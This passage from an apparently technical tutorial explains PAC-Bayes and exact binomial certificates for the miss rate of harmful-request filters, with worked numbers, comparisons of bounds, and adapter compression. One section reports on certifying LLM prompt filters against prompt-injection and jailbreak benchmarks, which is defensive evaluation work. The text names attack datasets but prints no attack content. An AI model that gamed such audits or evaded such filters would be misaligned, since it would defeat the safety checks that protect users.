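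Alquier points out that a poor choice of λ does more damage with the Gibbs posterior than with other ways of selecting a filter. It loosens the certificate in either case, but with the Gibbs posterior it also changes which filters the product uses and how well they work.

### Choosing λ

In general, an auditor who finds no misses cannot then switch to the right-hand column of the table and report 0.19%. The certificate for each λ can be false in up to 5% of audits, and these need not be the same audits for every λ. The lowest of several limits is false whenever any of them is false, so it can be false in more than 5% of audits.

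Catoni shows an exception when the developer fixed a single filter before the audit: the auditor can then choose the best λ after seeing the data, without correcting the bound for that choice. For any λ, the limit rises with the number of misses, so it is false exactly when the count is at or below a cut-off that depends on λ. At least one λ therefore gives a false limit only when the count is at or below the highest of these cut-offs, which has a probability of at most 5%.

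In the running example, the best λ in hindsight is about 1,010, and the limit is still 1.65%. Catoni's illustration has an observed error rate of 20% on 1,000 examples, which gives a limit of 24.02% at 99% confidence, reached at λ = 234.

This argument fails once the developer can choose among filters, because chance makes different filters look better than they are in different audits. The auditor then needs another way to handle λ.

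The cheapest is to guess it in advance. Catoni gives an approximate formula for the best value, which for a single λ becomes

$$\lambda\approx\sqrt{\frac{2m\,[\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\beta)]}{r(1-r)}} .$$

An auditor can guess the miss rate from a pilot study or from the previous version of the filter. If the guess is 1% and the expected KL divergence is zero, the formula gives λ ≈ 1,100. If the audit then finds 20 misses, the limit is again 1.65%, so the guess for λ doesn't have to be precise. A badly wrong guess about the miss rate loosens the limit more. With λ = 3,000, an auditor who expected almost no misses and found 100 would have to certify a limit of 9.48%.

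Alternatively, the auditor can list several values of λ in advance and divide β among them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. The auditor can therefore report the lowest limit. Using N values with equal shares adds ln N to ln(1/β). Alquier compares two grids. One contains every whole number from 1 to m, which here adds ln 2,000 = 7.60 nats. The other contains only the powers of e between 1 and m. There are eight of these when m = 2,000, so they add ln 8 = 2.08 nats.

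Catoni uses an infinite grid of powers α⁰, α¹, α² and so on, for some α > 1. An infinite grid can't have equal shares of β, so the value αʲ receives a share 1/((j+1)(j+2)), and these shares add up to 1. With α = 2, the best choice for the example is λ = 2,048, which adds 5.05 nats.

The last option is to leave λ free. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove a version that holds for all λ > 0 and all posteriors at once:

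$$R(Q)\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lambda\, r(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2m}}{\beta}}{m}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}} .$$

The auditor may choose the λ that gives the lowest limit after looking at the data. To allow for this choice, the bound replaces ln(1/β) with ln((2+√(2m))/β), which raises that term from 3.00 to 7.17 nats in the example. The best λ is then about 1,496 and the limit is 2.09%. Lamb and colleagues use this version for their certificates, whereas the earlier work on language models they build on used a fixed λ.

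| How the auditor sets λ | Nats added to ln(1/β) | Limit for 20 misses in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1,000, fixed in advance | 0 | 1.65% |
| Best of eight powers of e | 2.08 | 1.89% |
| Free λ | 4.18 | 2.09% |
| Catoni's grid, doubling each time | 5.05 | 2.21% |
| Best whole number from 1 to 2,000 | 7.60 | 2.39% |

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the extra term small, which is fair when the KL divergence is tens or hundreds of nats, as it can be for a trained filter. In this example, the extra 4.18 nats are the largest part of the allowance for uncertainty, and a short grid gives a tighter bound. The free version is useful because it needs no guess about the miss rate. If the audit had found no misses, the free version would have given a bound of 0.36%, while the eight-value grid would have given 0.60% because its largest λ is only 1,097.

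If the filter was fixed in advance, the issuer doesn't need a free λ and can certify a miss rate of at most 1.65%. If the developer instead picked the filter from 20 versions with equal prior weights, the KL divergence is 3.0 nats, which raises the limit to 2.02% with λ = 1,000 fixed in advance, or 2.36% with λ free.

### The same limit from the binary KL

Many papers and software packages calculate a PAC-Bayes certificate without mentioning λ. They use the Seeger–Langford bound, which states that with probability at least 1 − β, every posterior satisfies

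$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;K,\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\xi(m)}{\beta}}{m},$$

where kl is the divergence between two yes/no probabilities defined in the previous section. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality, and finding it is called inverting the binary KL.

In the example, the limit on the divergence is K = 7.174/2,000 = 0.003587. The auditor tries values of R above the observed 1%. At R = 2.0% the divergence is 0.003119, which is within the limit, but at 2.2% it is 0.004189, which exceeds it. Narrowing the interval gives 2.09%, the same as the free-λ bound.

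The agreement is exact, because the binary KL is itself the result of a maximisation. When R is greater than r,

$$\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)=\max_{t>0}\Big\{-t\,r-\ln\big(1-(1-e^{-t})R\big)\Big\}.$$

Catoni's proof bounds m times the expression in braces, with t = λ/m. The maximum is at most K exactly when the expression is at most K for every t. Solving the inequality for R at each t gives Catoni's bound for the corresponding λ, so R is at most the smallest of these bounds.

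Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best λ directly:

$$\lambda=m\ln\frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)} .$$

With r = 1% and R = 2.09%, this is about 1,496, as before. Someone checking a certificate can calculate it both ways, and if the results differ by more than rounding, one of the calculations is wrong.

The proof of the Seeger–Langford bound also explains the extra term. It follows the same steps as Catoni's proof but uses the score exp(m·kl(r(f)‖R(f))) instead of W(f). For yes/no outcomes, the average of this score is at most

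$$\xi(m)=\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\Big(\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{m-k},$$

a number that depends only on m. For m = 2,000 it is about 57, where W averages 1. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use the simpler upper limit 2 + √(2m), which is 65.2 here and follows from work by Maurer. Other authors write 2√m, which is 89.4 and would raise the certificate from 2.09% to 2.12%. Two auditors with identical data can therefore report slightly different limits, both of them valid.

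### McAllester's square-root form

The binary KL has no simple inverse, so many authors replace it with something easier to solve. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(r‖R) is at least 2(R − r)². Substituting this into the Seeger–Langford bound gives an improved version of David McAllester's original bound:

$$R(Q)\;\le\;r(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}} .$$

In the example, the square root is 4.23%, so the limit is 5.23%. This is two and a half times the 2.09% from the same data and K. One of McAllester's original forms, which Alquier reproduces, has larger constants and gives 9.66%.

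The square-root form is loose here because it adds the same margin whatever the observed miss rate. The observed rate varies much less when misses are rare. With 2,000 requests, its standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points if the true rate is 1%, and 1.1 points if it is 50%. Pinsker's inequality gives a margin wide enough for a 50% rate in every case. With an observed rate of 1%, the auditor would need about 36,000 labelled harmful requests to bring the square-root limit down to 2.09%.

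A simpler bound that also bears Catoni's name has the same weakness. Alquier uses it to introduce the subject:

$$R(Q)\;\le\;r(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8m}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\lambda}.$$

Another version of Catoni's bound replaces the exact exponential moment with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome between 0 and 1 and so doesn't account for how rare misses are. This version gives an upper limit of 7.55% on the miss rate with λ = 1,000, and 3.74% even with the best λ, about 219. A certificate that cites "Catoni's bound" should therefore show which formula it uses.

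Better approximations are available. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive

$$R(Q)\;\le\;r(Q)+K+\sqrt{2\,r(Q)\,K},$$

and García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, arrive at the same formula by another route. An older bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin has 2K where this one has K.

| Formula | 20 misses in 2,000 | No misses in 2,000 |
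|---|---|---|
| Free λ, or binary-KL inversion | 2.09% | 0.36% |
| r + K + √(2rK) | 2.21% | 0.36% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 2.56% | 0.72% |
| McAllester, improved constants | 5.23% | 4.23% |

García-Pérez and colleagues compare several such formulas and find that r + K + √(2rK) is the tightest when r and K are both small, as they usually are for a filter fixed in advance. The square-root form becomes the tightest of the approximations as K grows, so it can be a reasonable choice for a heavily trained filter.

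These formulas are mainly useful during training, because an explicit expression is easy to minimise. For the final certificate, a computer can invert the binary KL in a fraction of a second, and none of the approximations improves on the result.

### An audit with no misses

When r and the KL divergence are both zero, the numerator of the fixed-λ bound no longer depends on λ:

$$R\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}} .$$

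As λ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the bound approaches 1 − β^(1/m). At 95% confidence, this is 0.15% for 2,000 requests and 0.99% for 300. A filter with miss rate R catches all of m independent harmful requests with probability (1 − R)^m, and setting this equal to β and solving for R gives the same bound.

Catoni extends the result to filters chosen using the audit data. With probability at least 1 − β, every posterior with no observed misses satisfies

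$$R(Q)\;\le\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta)}{m}\right).$$

If the developer chose among several filters, the auditor has to commit to this form before seeing the data, which is risky. With λ = 1,000,000 and a KL divergence of zero, the limit on the miss rate is 0.15% if the audit finds no misses but 22% if it finds one.

For a single filter fixed in advance, the auditor can choose λ after counting the misses, so there is no risk of guessing it badly. Catoni's bound then equals the Clopper–Pearson limit, the exact held-out limit, if there are no misses, and is higher if there are any.

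## When a plain held-out bound is better

For the running example of 20 misses in 2,000 harmful requests, Catoni's bound gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 1.65% with a fixed λ and 2.09% with a free one. The exact held-out limit (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) is 1.45%. It needs no prior or λ, but it is valid only if the developer fixed the filter before the audit.

### The exact limit for a fixed filter

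If the filter is fixed in advance, each audit request is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "miss" with probability R, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the largest miss rate at which k or fewer misses would still have probability β or more:

$$B=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{m-i}\ \ge\ \beta\Big\}.$$

In the example, an audit finds 20 or fewer misses with probability 7.1% if the true miss rate is 1.4%, and 3.4% if it is 1.5%. The probability falls to 5% at a miss rate of 1.45%. This rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 = 21 and m − k = 1,980, which a spreadsheet calculates as BETA.INV(0.95, 21, 1980).

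Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this limit "essentially, perfectly tight", because it fails almost exactly as often as its stated β allows. Catoni's bound fails less often than that. If the true miss rate were 1.65%, only about 1% of audits would find 20 or fewer misses, so an auditor who asks for 95% confidence gets a bound as loose as an exact one at about 99%. The extra looseness comes from Markov's inequality, which replaces the exact binomial probability with an upper limit on it.

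A different PAC-Bayes bound of the usual kind would not recover this loss. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma et al., 2021) studies a general theorem that yields Catoni's bound, the Seeger–Langford bound and many others, depending on the function used to compare observed and true error rates. When the posterior equals the prior, no choice of function gives a tighter bound than the Chernoff bound, kl(k/m‖R) ≤ ln(1/β)/m, which Catoni's bound already matches at its best λ.

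| Misses among 2,000 | Exact limit | Catoni, best λ | Catoni, free λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.36% |
| 20 | 1.45% | 1.65% | 2.09% |
| 100 | 5.88% | 6.28% | 7.06% |

Closing these small differences takes many more labels. With an observed miss rate of 1%, Catoni's bound at the best λ reaches 1.45% with about 3,800 harmful requests, while the free-λ version needs about 10,000.

Langford also warns against the common shortcut of treating the observed error rate as normally distributed and adding a multiple of its standard error. For 20 misses in 2,000, this gives an upper limit of 1.37%, but a filter with that miss rate would produce 20 or fewer misses in about 9% of audits rather than the intended 5%. If an audit finds no misses, the shortcut gives an upper limit of zero.

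### Planning an audit with no misses

If the filter misses none of m harmful requests, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − β^(1/m), or about 3/m at 95% confidence. To certify a miss rate of at most 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 harmful requests with no misses. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the auditor has to label about three million requests to find that many.

A filter that meets the target can still fail such an audit. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 requests without a miss. Allowing a miss or two makes the audit longer, but good filters are more likely to pass.

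| Misses allowed | Harmful requests needed to certify 0.1% | Chance of passing if R = 0.05% | Chance of passing if R = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |

The auditor has to choose the row before starting. Suppose the auditor plans for 2,995 requests, finds one miss and then extends the audit to 4,742 in the hope of finding no more. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass this two-stage audit 7.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

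### Choosing from a short list

Many filters give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the developer tests 100 candidate thresholds on the audit sample and picks one that misses 20 of the 2,000 requests. The exact limit of 1.45% no longer applies, because the developer used the audit data to choose the threshold.

The Bonferroni correction gives each of the 100 candidates an equal share of the permitted error, 0.05/100 = 0.05%, just as it would for the values in a grid of λ. The exact limit at that stricter level is 1.96%. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes calculation is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the free-λ bound is 2.49%.

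| Candidates, equal weights | Exact limit with Bonferroni | Catoni, free λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 2.09% |
| 20 | 1.80% | 2.36% |
| 100 | 1.96% | 2.49% |
| 10,000 | 2.37% | 2.85% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73% | 3.18% |

The exact limit stays ahead even with a million candidates, so a long list is not in itself a reason to use PAC-Bayes.

The shares don't have to be equal. Langford's Occam's Razor bound gives each filter f the exact limit at level βP(f), where P is a prior fixed in advance. A developer who expects to keep last year's threshold could give it half the weight and divide the rest among the other 99. With 20 misses, the limit is 1.54% if the developer keeps last year's threshold and 2.03%, barely worse than with equal shares, if the developer chooses another. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still calls it an open question whether PAC-Bayes bounds can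 be as tight as the Occam's Razor bound.

Langford proves that nobody can improve the Occam's Razor bound much without extra information about the problem. Thresholds provide this because they have a natural order. Haroon and Fleming (2026) use such an order in *Certified Safety Curation* to select recorded robot runs as training data. They test thresholds in a sequence fixed beforehand, each at the full error level, and stop at the first failure.

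For a filter, the auditor would set a target, say 1.5%, and test thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. No correction is necessary, because a false certificate requires passing the first threshold in the sequence whose true miss rate is above the target, which happens with probability at most β. With 2,000 requests, a threshold passes this test with up to 20 misses, whereas the Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates would allow only 13. However, the auditor can certify only the target, even if the data would have supported a lower limit.

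### Where PAC-Bayes earns its cost

Bonferroni works only when the list of filters is countable. If a developer tunes a filter's parameters continuously, every individual setting has prior weight zero, so the corrected limit is 100%. PAC-Bayes can still give a useful limit, because a posterior spread over a region of settings has a finite KL divergence from the prior. The next section covers this case and compression, which turns a trained network back into an item on a countable list.

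Spreading the posterior can help with a finite list too. Suppose 40 of the 100 thresholds average 20 misses, and the product picks one of the 40 at random for each request. The KL divergence falls from ln 100 to ln(100/40) ≈ 0.92 nats. With λ = 1,000 fixed in advance, Catoni's bound gives 1.76%, which is lower than the 1.96% that Bonferroni gives for a single threshold. The certificate covers only the random choice, and any one of the 40 thresholds may have a higher miss rate.

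The exact binomial limit also applies to a randomised filter if the developer fixed the filter before the audit and it makes a fresh random choice for each request. The number of misses is then still binomial, so randomness alone is not a reason to use PAC-Bayes.

The other case is a shortage of data, where holding requests out of training costs most. Langford notes that for some learning problems the extra examples would cut the error rate from 50% to zero. A rough break-even point follows from the no-miss version of Catoni's bound. Suppose a developer has m harmful requests and either holds out h of them for an exact limit or trains and certifies on all m. If there are no misses either way, PAC-Bayes gives the lower limit when

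$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\;<\;\Big(\frac{m}{h}-1\Big)\ln\frac1\beta .$$

With 100 harmful requests, holding out 50 gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate at best. PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound only if training moves the posterior less than 3.0 nats from the prior, which is about as far as choosing one filter from 20 that the prior weights equally. If the developer holds out only 10 requests, that threshold rises to 27 nats.

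Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) work in this range in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*. They adapt large models by learning only a few weights for blending existing models, which keeps the KL divergence small regardless of model size. They obtain upper bounds on error below 100% from as few as 100 examples, which they consider too few to split into training and validation sets. Their certificates cover a predictor that draws new blending weights for every input.

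In direct comparisons, held-out bounds have usually been tighter. Langford trained support vector machines on eight datasets of 145 to 1,428 examples. The PAC-Bayes bounds were informative but, even when computed from all the data, "still not competitive with the test set bounds" computed from a held-out 30%.

Foong and colleagues tested PAC-Bayes under more favorable conditions. They used artificial classification tasks with only 30 data points each, and tuned the learning method, the prior and the bound on 80,000 practice tasks. The PAC-Bayes bound was slightly lower than the Chernoff held-out bound, but the exact held-out bound, with 12 points for training and 18 for testing, was the lowest.

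However, the classifier with that lowest limit had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier, because it was trained on less than half the data. A developer who compared only the certificates would have chosen the worse classifier.

### Tuning against the same audit

All these limits assume that the developer wrote the list or the prior without seeing the audit results. But developers often run an audit, look at the misses, fix the filter and run the audit again. In the extreme case, the developer adds the 20 missed requests to a blocklist, word for word. The next audit on the same sample finds no misses and gives a plain limit of 0.15%, but the true miss rate is still about 1%.

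Hiding the individual requests helps but does not solve the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that adaptive reuse "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself", and shows that limits on description length can restore validity. This approach counts every filter the developer might have ended up with.

Suppose the developer submits 20 versions in turn and learns only whether each one passed. If each step depends only on earlier answers, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possible final filters, and the table above gives a limit of 2.73% for a final filter with 20 misses. If the audit instead reports the exact number of misses, each round has 2,001 possible answers and the limit rises to about 10.5%. Each extra detail the audit reveals therefore loosens the certificate, whether or not the developer deliberately uses it.

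### Certifying a fixed pool of prompts

Jawad and colleagues compare a method that avoids reusing data with one that reuses it and adjusts its bound to account for that. Their filters are general-purpose language models prompted to answer "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". Many hosted models don't provide a score that a developer could threshold, so the main thing left to adjust is the wording of the system prompt. They aim to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while certifying, with 90% confidence, that the miss rate is below a target of 10%, 20% or 30%.

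The first method, CPS, generates 20 prompts by running an automatic prompt optimiser on different subsamples of the training data. It then uses the certification data for the first time, to calculate the exact limit for each prompt at the Bonferroni level of 0.10/20 = 0.5%. Among the prompts whose limit is below the target, it returns the one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing.

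The main tests use prompt injections rather than ordinary harmful requests. The certification sets contain 903 attacks from BIPIA, which hides injections in documents, and 149 from Deepset, which contains direct injections and jailbreaks. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt may miss at most 67 of the BIPIA attacks (7.4%) but only 5 of the Deepset attacks (3.4%), so a prompt must perform much better to be certified on the smaller set.

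### Searching through a reusable holdout

The second method, CRISP, uses certification results to guide the search. It starts from one simple prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to allow more harmless inputs, and rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt to block more attacks. The model gets examples only from the training data.

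The certification attacks sit behind a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which Jawad and colleagues adapted from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). For each new prompt it works as follows:

1. It calculates an exact limit from the training attacks. If this guess is above the target, it rejects the prompt without touching the certification data.
2. Otherwise it calculates the limit from the certification attacks. If the guess is higher, it releases the guess, so the search learns only that the check succeeded.
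3. If the check fails, it releases a rounded version of the miss rate on the certification attacks, plus a margin, and records a failure.

After i checks and f failures, the next limit uses the error level

$$\beta_{i,f}=\frac{\beta\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where ν counts the possible histories with that many checks and failures, including the rounded values that each failure might have released. The levels add up to at most β over all possible histories. This is the same counting argument as for the 20 yes-or-no answers, but with unequal shares.

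With β = 10%, the first check uses a level of 3.7%. After ten successful checks, the level is 0.03%. If one of those ten had failed and released a value rounded down to a multiple of two percentage points, the level would be 0.000015%. CRISP can therefore continue through many successful checks but few failed ones, and it stops when a failed check leaves no valid rounding.

Small training sets also limit the search. Deepset's training split contains 58 attacks. With a 10% target, even a prompt that catches all 58 can pass the first step only while the error level is above 0.22%. By the formula, the whole search can therefore include at most four checks.

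The table gives the results on separate test data. Each cell shows the miss rate, followed by the share of harmless inputs allowed.

| Filter model and target | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% | none | 2%, 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
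| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | none | 1%, 78% | none | 4%, 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | none | 14%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. For comparison, the unoptimised starting prompt missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, and CPS did so in eight.

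At least one of the four failures has little to do with sample size. With 903 attacks and a 20% target, a prompt could miss about one attack in six and still qualify, so evidently none of the 20 prompts in the pool for GPT-5.4 mini was that good. CRISP can write a new prompt in that situation. But when both methods succeed, CRISP can block more harmless inputs than CPS, as in the first row, where it blocks 42% and CPS blocks 16%.

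Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, because a single split tests the guarantee only once. At a 20% target, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data. At a 30% target, all 50 did. The guarantee requires only 90% to meet the target, and the average test miss rates were 9% and 15% respectively, so CRISP is considerably more conservative than it needs to be. The splits all come from the same pool of examples, so they test the procedure but not its performance on new kinds of attack. A further test, in which an attacker makes repeated attempts, belongs in the section on adaptive attack because the guarantee does not cover it.

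The targets are also loose for a harmful-request filter, since a 10% miss rate means one attack in ten gets through. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% with a pool of 20 prompts at the same confidence, CPS would need at least 528 attacks and a prompt that misses none of them.

### How often an issued certificate is false

CPS and CRISP sometimes return nothing, and this changes what their error rate means. Call a filter out of specification if its true miss rate is above the target. The guarantee is that

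$$\Pr[\text{certified and out of specification}]\le\beta .$$

A customer who holds a certificate wants to know something else: the probability that the filter is out of specification, given that it was certified. Dividing by the probability of certification gives

$$\Pr[\text{out of specification}\mid\text{certified}]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\Pr[\text{certified}]},$$

which can be far larger than β if certificates are rare.

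Suppose an auditor certifies that a filter's miss rate is at most 1% whenever the filter catches all 300 harmful requests in a test. Developers submit 100 filters, of which 95 have a true miss rate of 1.2% and five have 0.1%. Each of the 95 passes with probability 2.7%, so on average 2.5 of them receive a false certificate. Each of the five good filters passes with probability 74%, so on average 3.7 of them are certified. About 41% of the certificates are therefore false, although no filter had more than a 5% chance of receiving a false one.

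Haroon and Fleming measured the same effect by repeating their certification procedure on 2,000 fresh samples per task, with β = 10%. The share of all runs that ended in a false certificate never exceeded 7.8%. On a navigation task where certificates were common, 7% of them were false. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, fewer than 1% of runs produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

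They suggest estimating the probability of certification from the audit data and reporting the resulting bound with the certificate. In their tests, this bound held in all 24 cases where the procedure certified at least a tenth of the time. It held in only one of the 16 cases where the procedure certified less often, and those are the cases where a customer most needs a reliable estimate.

Repeated audits raise the same problem even if the auditor draws a new sample every time. A filter with a miss rate just above 1% passes the 300-request audit with probability 4.9%. A developer who can keep trying and show only the successful result has about a 50% chance of obtaining a certificate for that filter within 14 attempts. The auditor can prevent this by dividing β among the attempts in advance, for example half for the first, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third. The first audit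 then needs 368 harmful requests without a miss, the second 437 and the third 505.

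## Certifying a filter trained on the audit data

Suppose a company writes a new policy, collects 2,000 harmful requests labelled under that policy, and needs to retrain a general-purpose filter to follow it. PAC-Bayes lets the company use all 2,000 requests both to train the filter and to certify it, but if the filter has billions of parameters, the KL term can be so large that the certificate is worthless.

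### A random filter or a single one

One way to keep the KL term finite is to randomise the filter. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the starting weights w₀, and the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights w. If both have standard deviation σ in every direction,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If training moves each of 32 parameters by σ, the KL divergence is 16 nats. With an average of 20 misses in 2,000, the free-λ limit is 3.3%. A larger σ lowers the KL divergence but adds more noise to the weights, and the filter has to keep working despite that noise.

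Such a certificate is awkward to use. As Kim and colleagues explain, the product must draw new weights for every request, so a user who resends a blocked request gets another draw. The developer also can't calculate r(Q) exactly, because it is an average over infinitely many filters. Adams and colleagues estimate it by sampling filters from the posterior, and give a formula for the sampling error. Testing 1,000 sampled filters on the audit requests takes two million filter runs. If they miss 1% of the requests on average, the developer can conclude with 99% confidence only that r(Q) is at most 2.5%.

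A limit on the random filter's miss rate also implies a weaker limit for the majority vote. Whenever the vote misses a request, filters with at least half the posterior weight miss it too, so the vote's miss rate is at most 2R(Q). *PAC-Bayes Analysis of Multi-view Learning* (2014) gives the same factor of two for a support vector machine and its randomised version. Doubling the limit can outweigh the benefit of randomising. In the previous section's example, a product that picked one of 40 thresholds at random had a limit of 1.76%. The middle threshold gives the same verdicts as the majority vote, so its limit is 3.5%, which is worse than the 1.96% that Bonferroni gives directly.

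Lamb and colleagues instead certify the one filter that the product will run. The posterior puts all its weight on that filter, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(f)), where P(f) is the filter's prior weight. As with Bonferroni, this requires a countable list of every filter that training could produce.

### A prior that counts bits

A code provides such a list. Before the audit, the developer fixes a decoder, a rule that turns strings of bits into filters. The code has to be prefix-free, meaning that no complete description is also the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the values 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of each description in bits, add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as prior weights, and

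$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ell\ln 2 .$$

Each bit costs 0.69 nats. Choosing one of 20 equally weighted versions takes 4.3 bits, which is the 3.0 nats of the earlier examples.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this idea to obtain the first informative bounds for language models that predict the next token. They start from the Solomonoff prior, which weights each model by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but any description the developer can write down is at least as long. Using that description's length instead gives a higher bound that is still valid.

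### The method of Lamb, Torr and Rudner

The method starts from an existing guardrail model and freezes its weights. Because the frozen model is part of the decoder, its billions of parameters add no bits to the description, which covers only the changes that training makes. Lamb and colleagues confine these changes to a small add-on called an adapter.

The standard adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, even the smallest version learns 8,192 numbers. Lamb and colleagues use a much smaller design called TinyLoRA, which changes a frozen matrix W₀ to

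$$W=W_0+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W₀, and the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices that the decoder can rebuild from a stored seed. Training changes only the u numbers vᵢ, and in the tied version all the matrices in a layer share the same vᵢ. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so the tied version with u = 1 has 32 trainable numbers.

From there, the procedure is as follows:

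1. Train the adapter in the ordinary way on the whole labelled sample.
2. Quantise it by rounding each number to one of a few levels. At two bits per number, the levels are −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale.
3. Try to shorten the result with the lossless compressor Brotli, and keep whichever version is shorter. One extra bit records the choice.
4. Put a code for the description's length in front, so that the decoder knows where the description ends.
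5. Run the quantised filter once over the same sample, count its errors, and put the count and the KL term into the free-λ version of Catoni's bound.

Lamb and colleagues' own adapter, LoRA-GT, changes the second step by using one 16-bit scale for the entire model instead of one per layer. The 32 numbers take 64 bits, so the total is 80 bits. With a scale for each layer, the scales would take 512 bits, for a total of 576.

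Sharing a scale makes the rounding cruder. The smallest scale that doesn't clip the largest value is two-thirds of that value, and any value below a third of the largest then rounds to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale that clips a few large values but keeps more of the small ones. Across 60 trained adapters, this reduced the average rounding error at two bits by 11%.

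### What 80 bits cost

The length code, known as Elias δ, needs

$$\lfloor\log_2 \ell\rfloor+2\big\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 \ell\rfloor+1)\big\rfloor+1$$

bits for a description of ℓ bits. For ℓ = 80 this is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits, so the total is 91 bits, or 63.1 nats.

Suppose the trained filter misses 20 of the 2,000 harmful requests. The free-λ bound adds 7.17 nats to the 63.1 to cover the confidence level and the choice of λ, so K = (63.1 + 7.17)/2,000 = 0.0351. Inverting the binary KL gives an upper limit of 6.2% on the miss rate, compared with 2.09% for a filter fixed before the audit. With a separate scale for each layer, the limit would be 22%.

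| Filter with 20 misses in 2,000 | Formula | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the audit | Exact held-out | 1.45% |
| Fixed before the audit | Free λ | 2.09% |
| 80-bit adapter | Occam's Razor, exact | 5.8% |
| 80-bit adapter | Free λ | 6.2% |
| 80-bit adapter | Square root, as in Lotfi and colleagues | 13.9% |
| 576-bit adapter | Free λ | 22% |

Lamb and colleagues compare several PAC-Bayes bounds and find theirs the tightest, but on average it is only about 1.5 percentage points tighter than the square-root forms. The square root loosens the bound less in their comparison than in the table because their filters make errors on roughly 15 to 20% of items.

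The table also shows that this kind of certificate doesn't need PAC-Bayes. A single filter with a 91-bit description has weight 2^(−91) on a countable list, so Langford's Occam's Razor bound from the previous section applies and gives a slightly lower limit. Lotfi and colleagues likewise note that a prior can limit a model's complexity without any posterior.

The 80 bits cover only the numbers and their scale. Lamb and colleagues also count the bits for the compression flag, the random seed and the choice of settings. If the seed takes 10 bits and the choice among six settings takes three, the limit rises to 6.7%. Packing the 32 numbers together would take 51 bits instead of 64, because the adapter uses only three of the four levels that two bits can distinguish.

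### How far to compress

Shortening the filter's description usually makes the filter worse, and the bound determines how many extra misses a shorter description is worth. In the example, the best λ is about 3,760, so each additional miss raises the certificate as much as 2.7 more bits of description would. Coarser rounding that saves 10 bits therefore lowers the certificate if it causes at most three extra misses.

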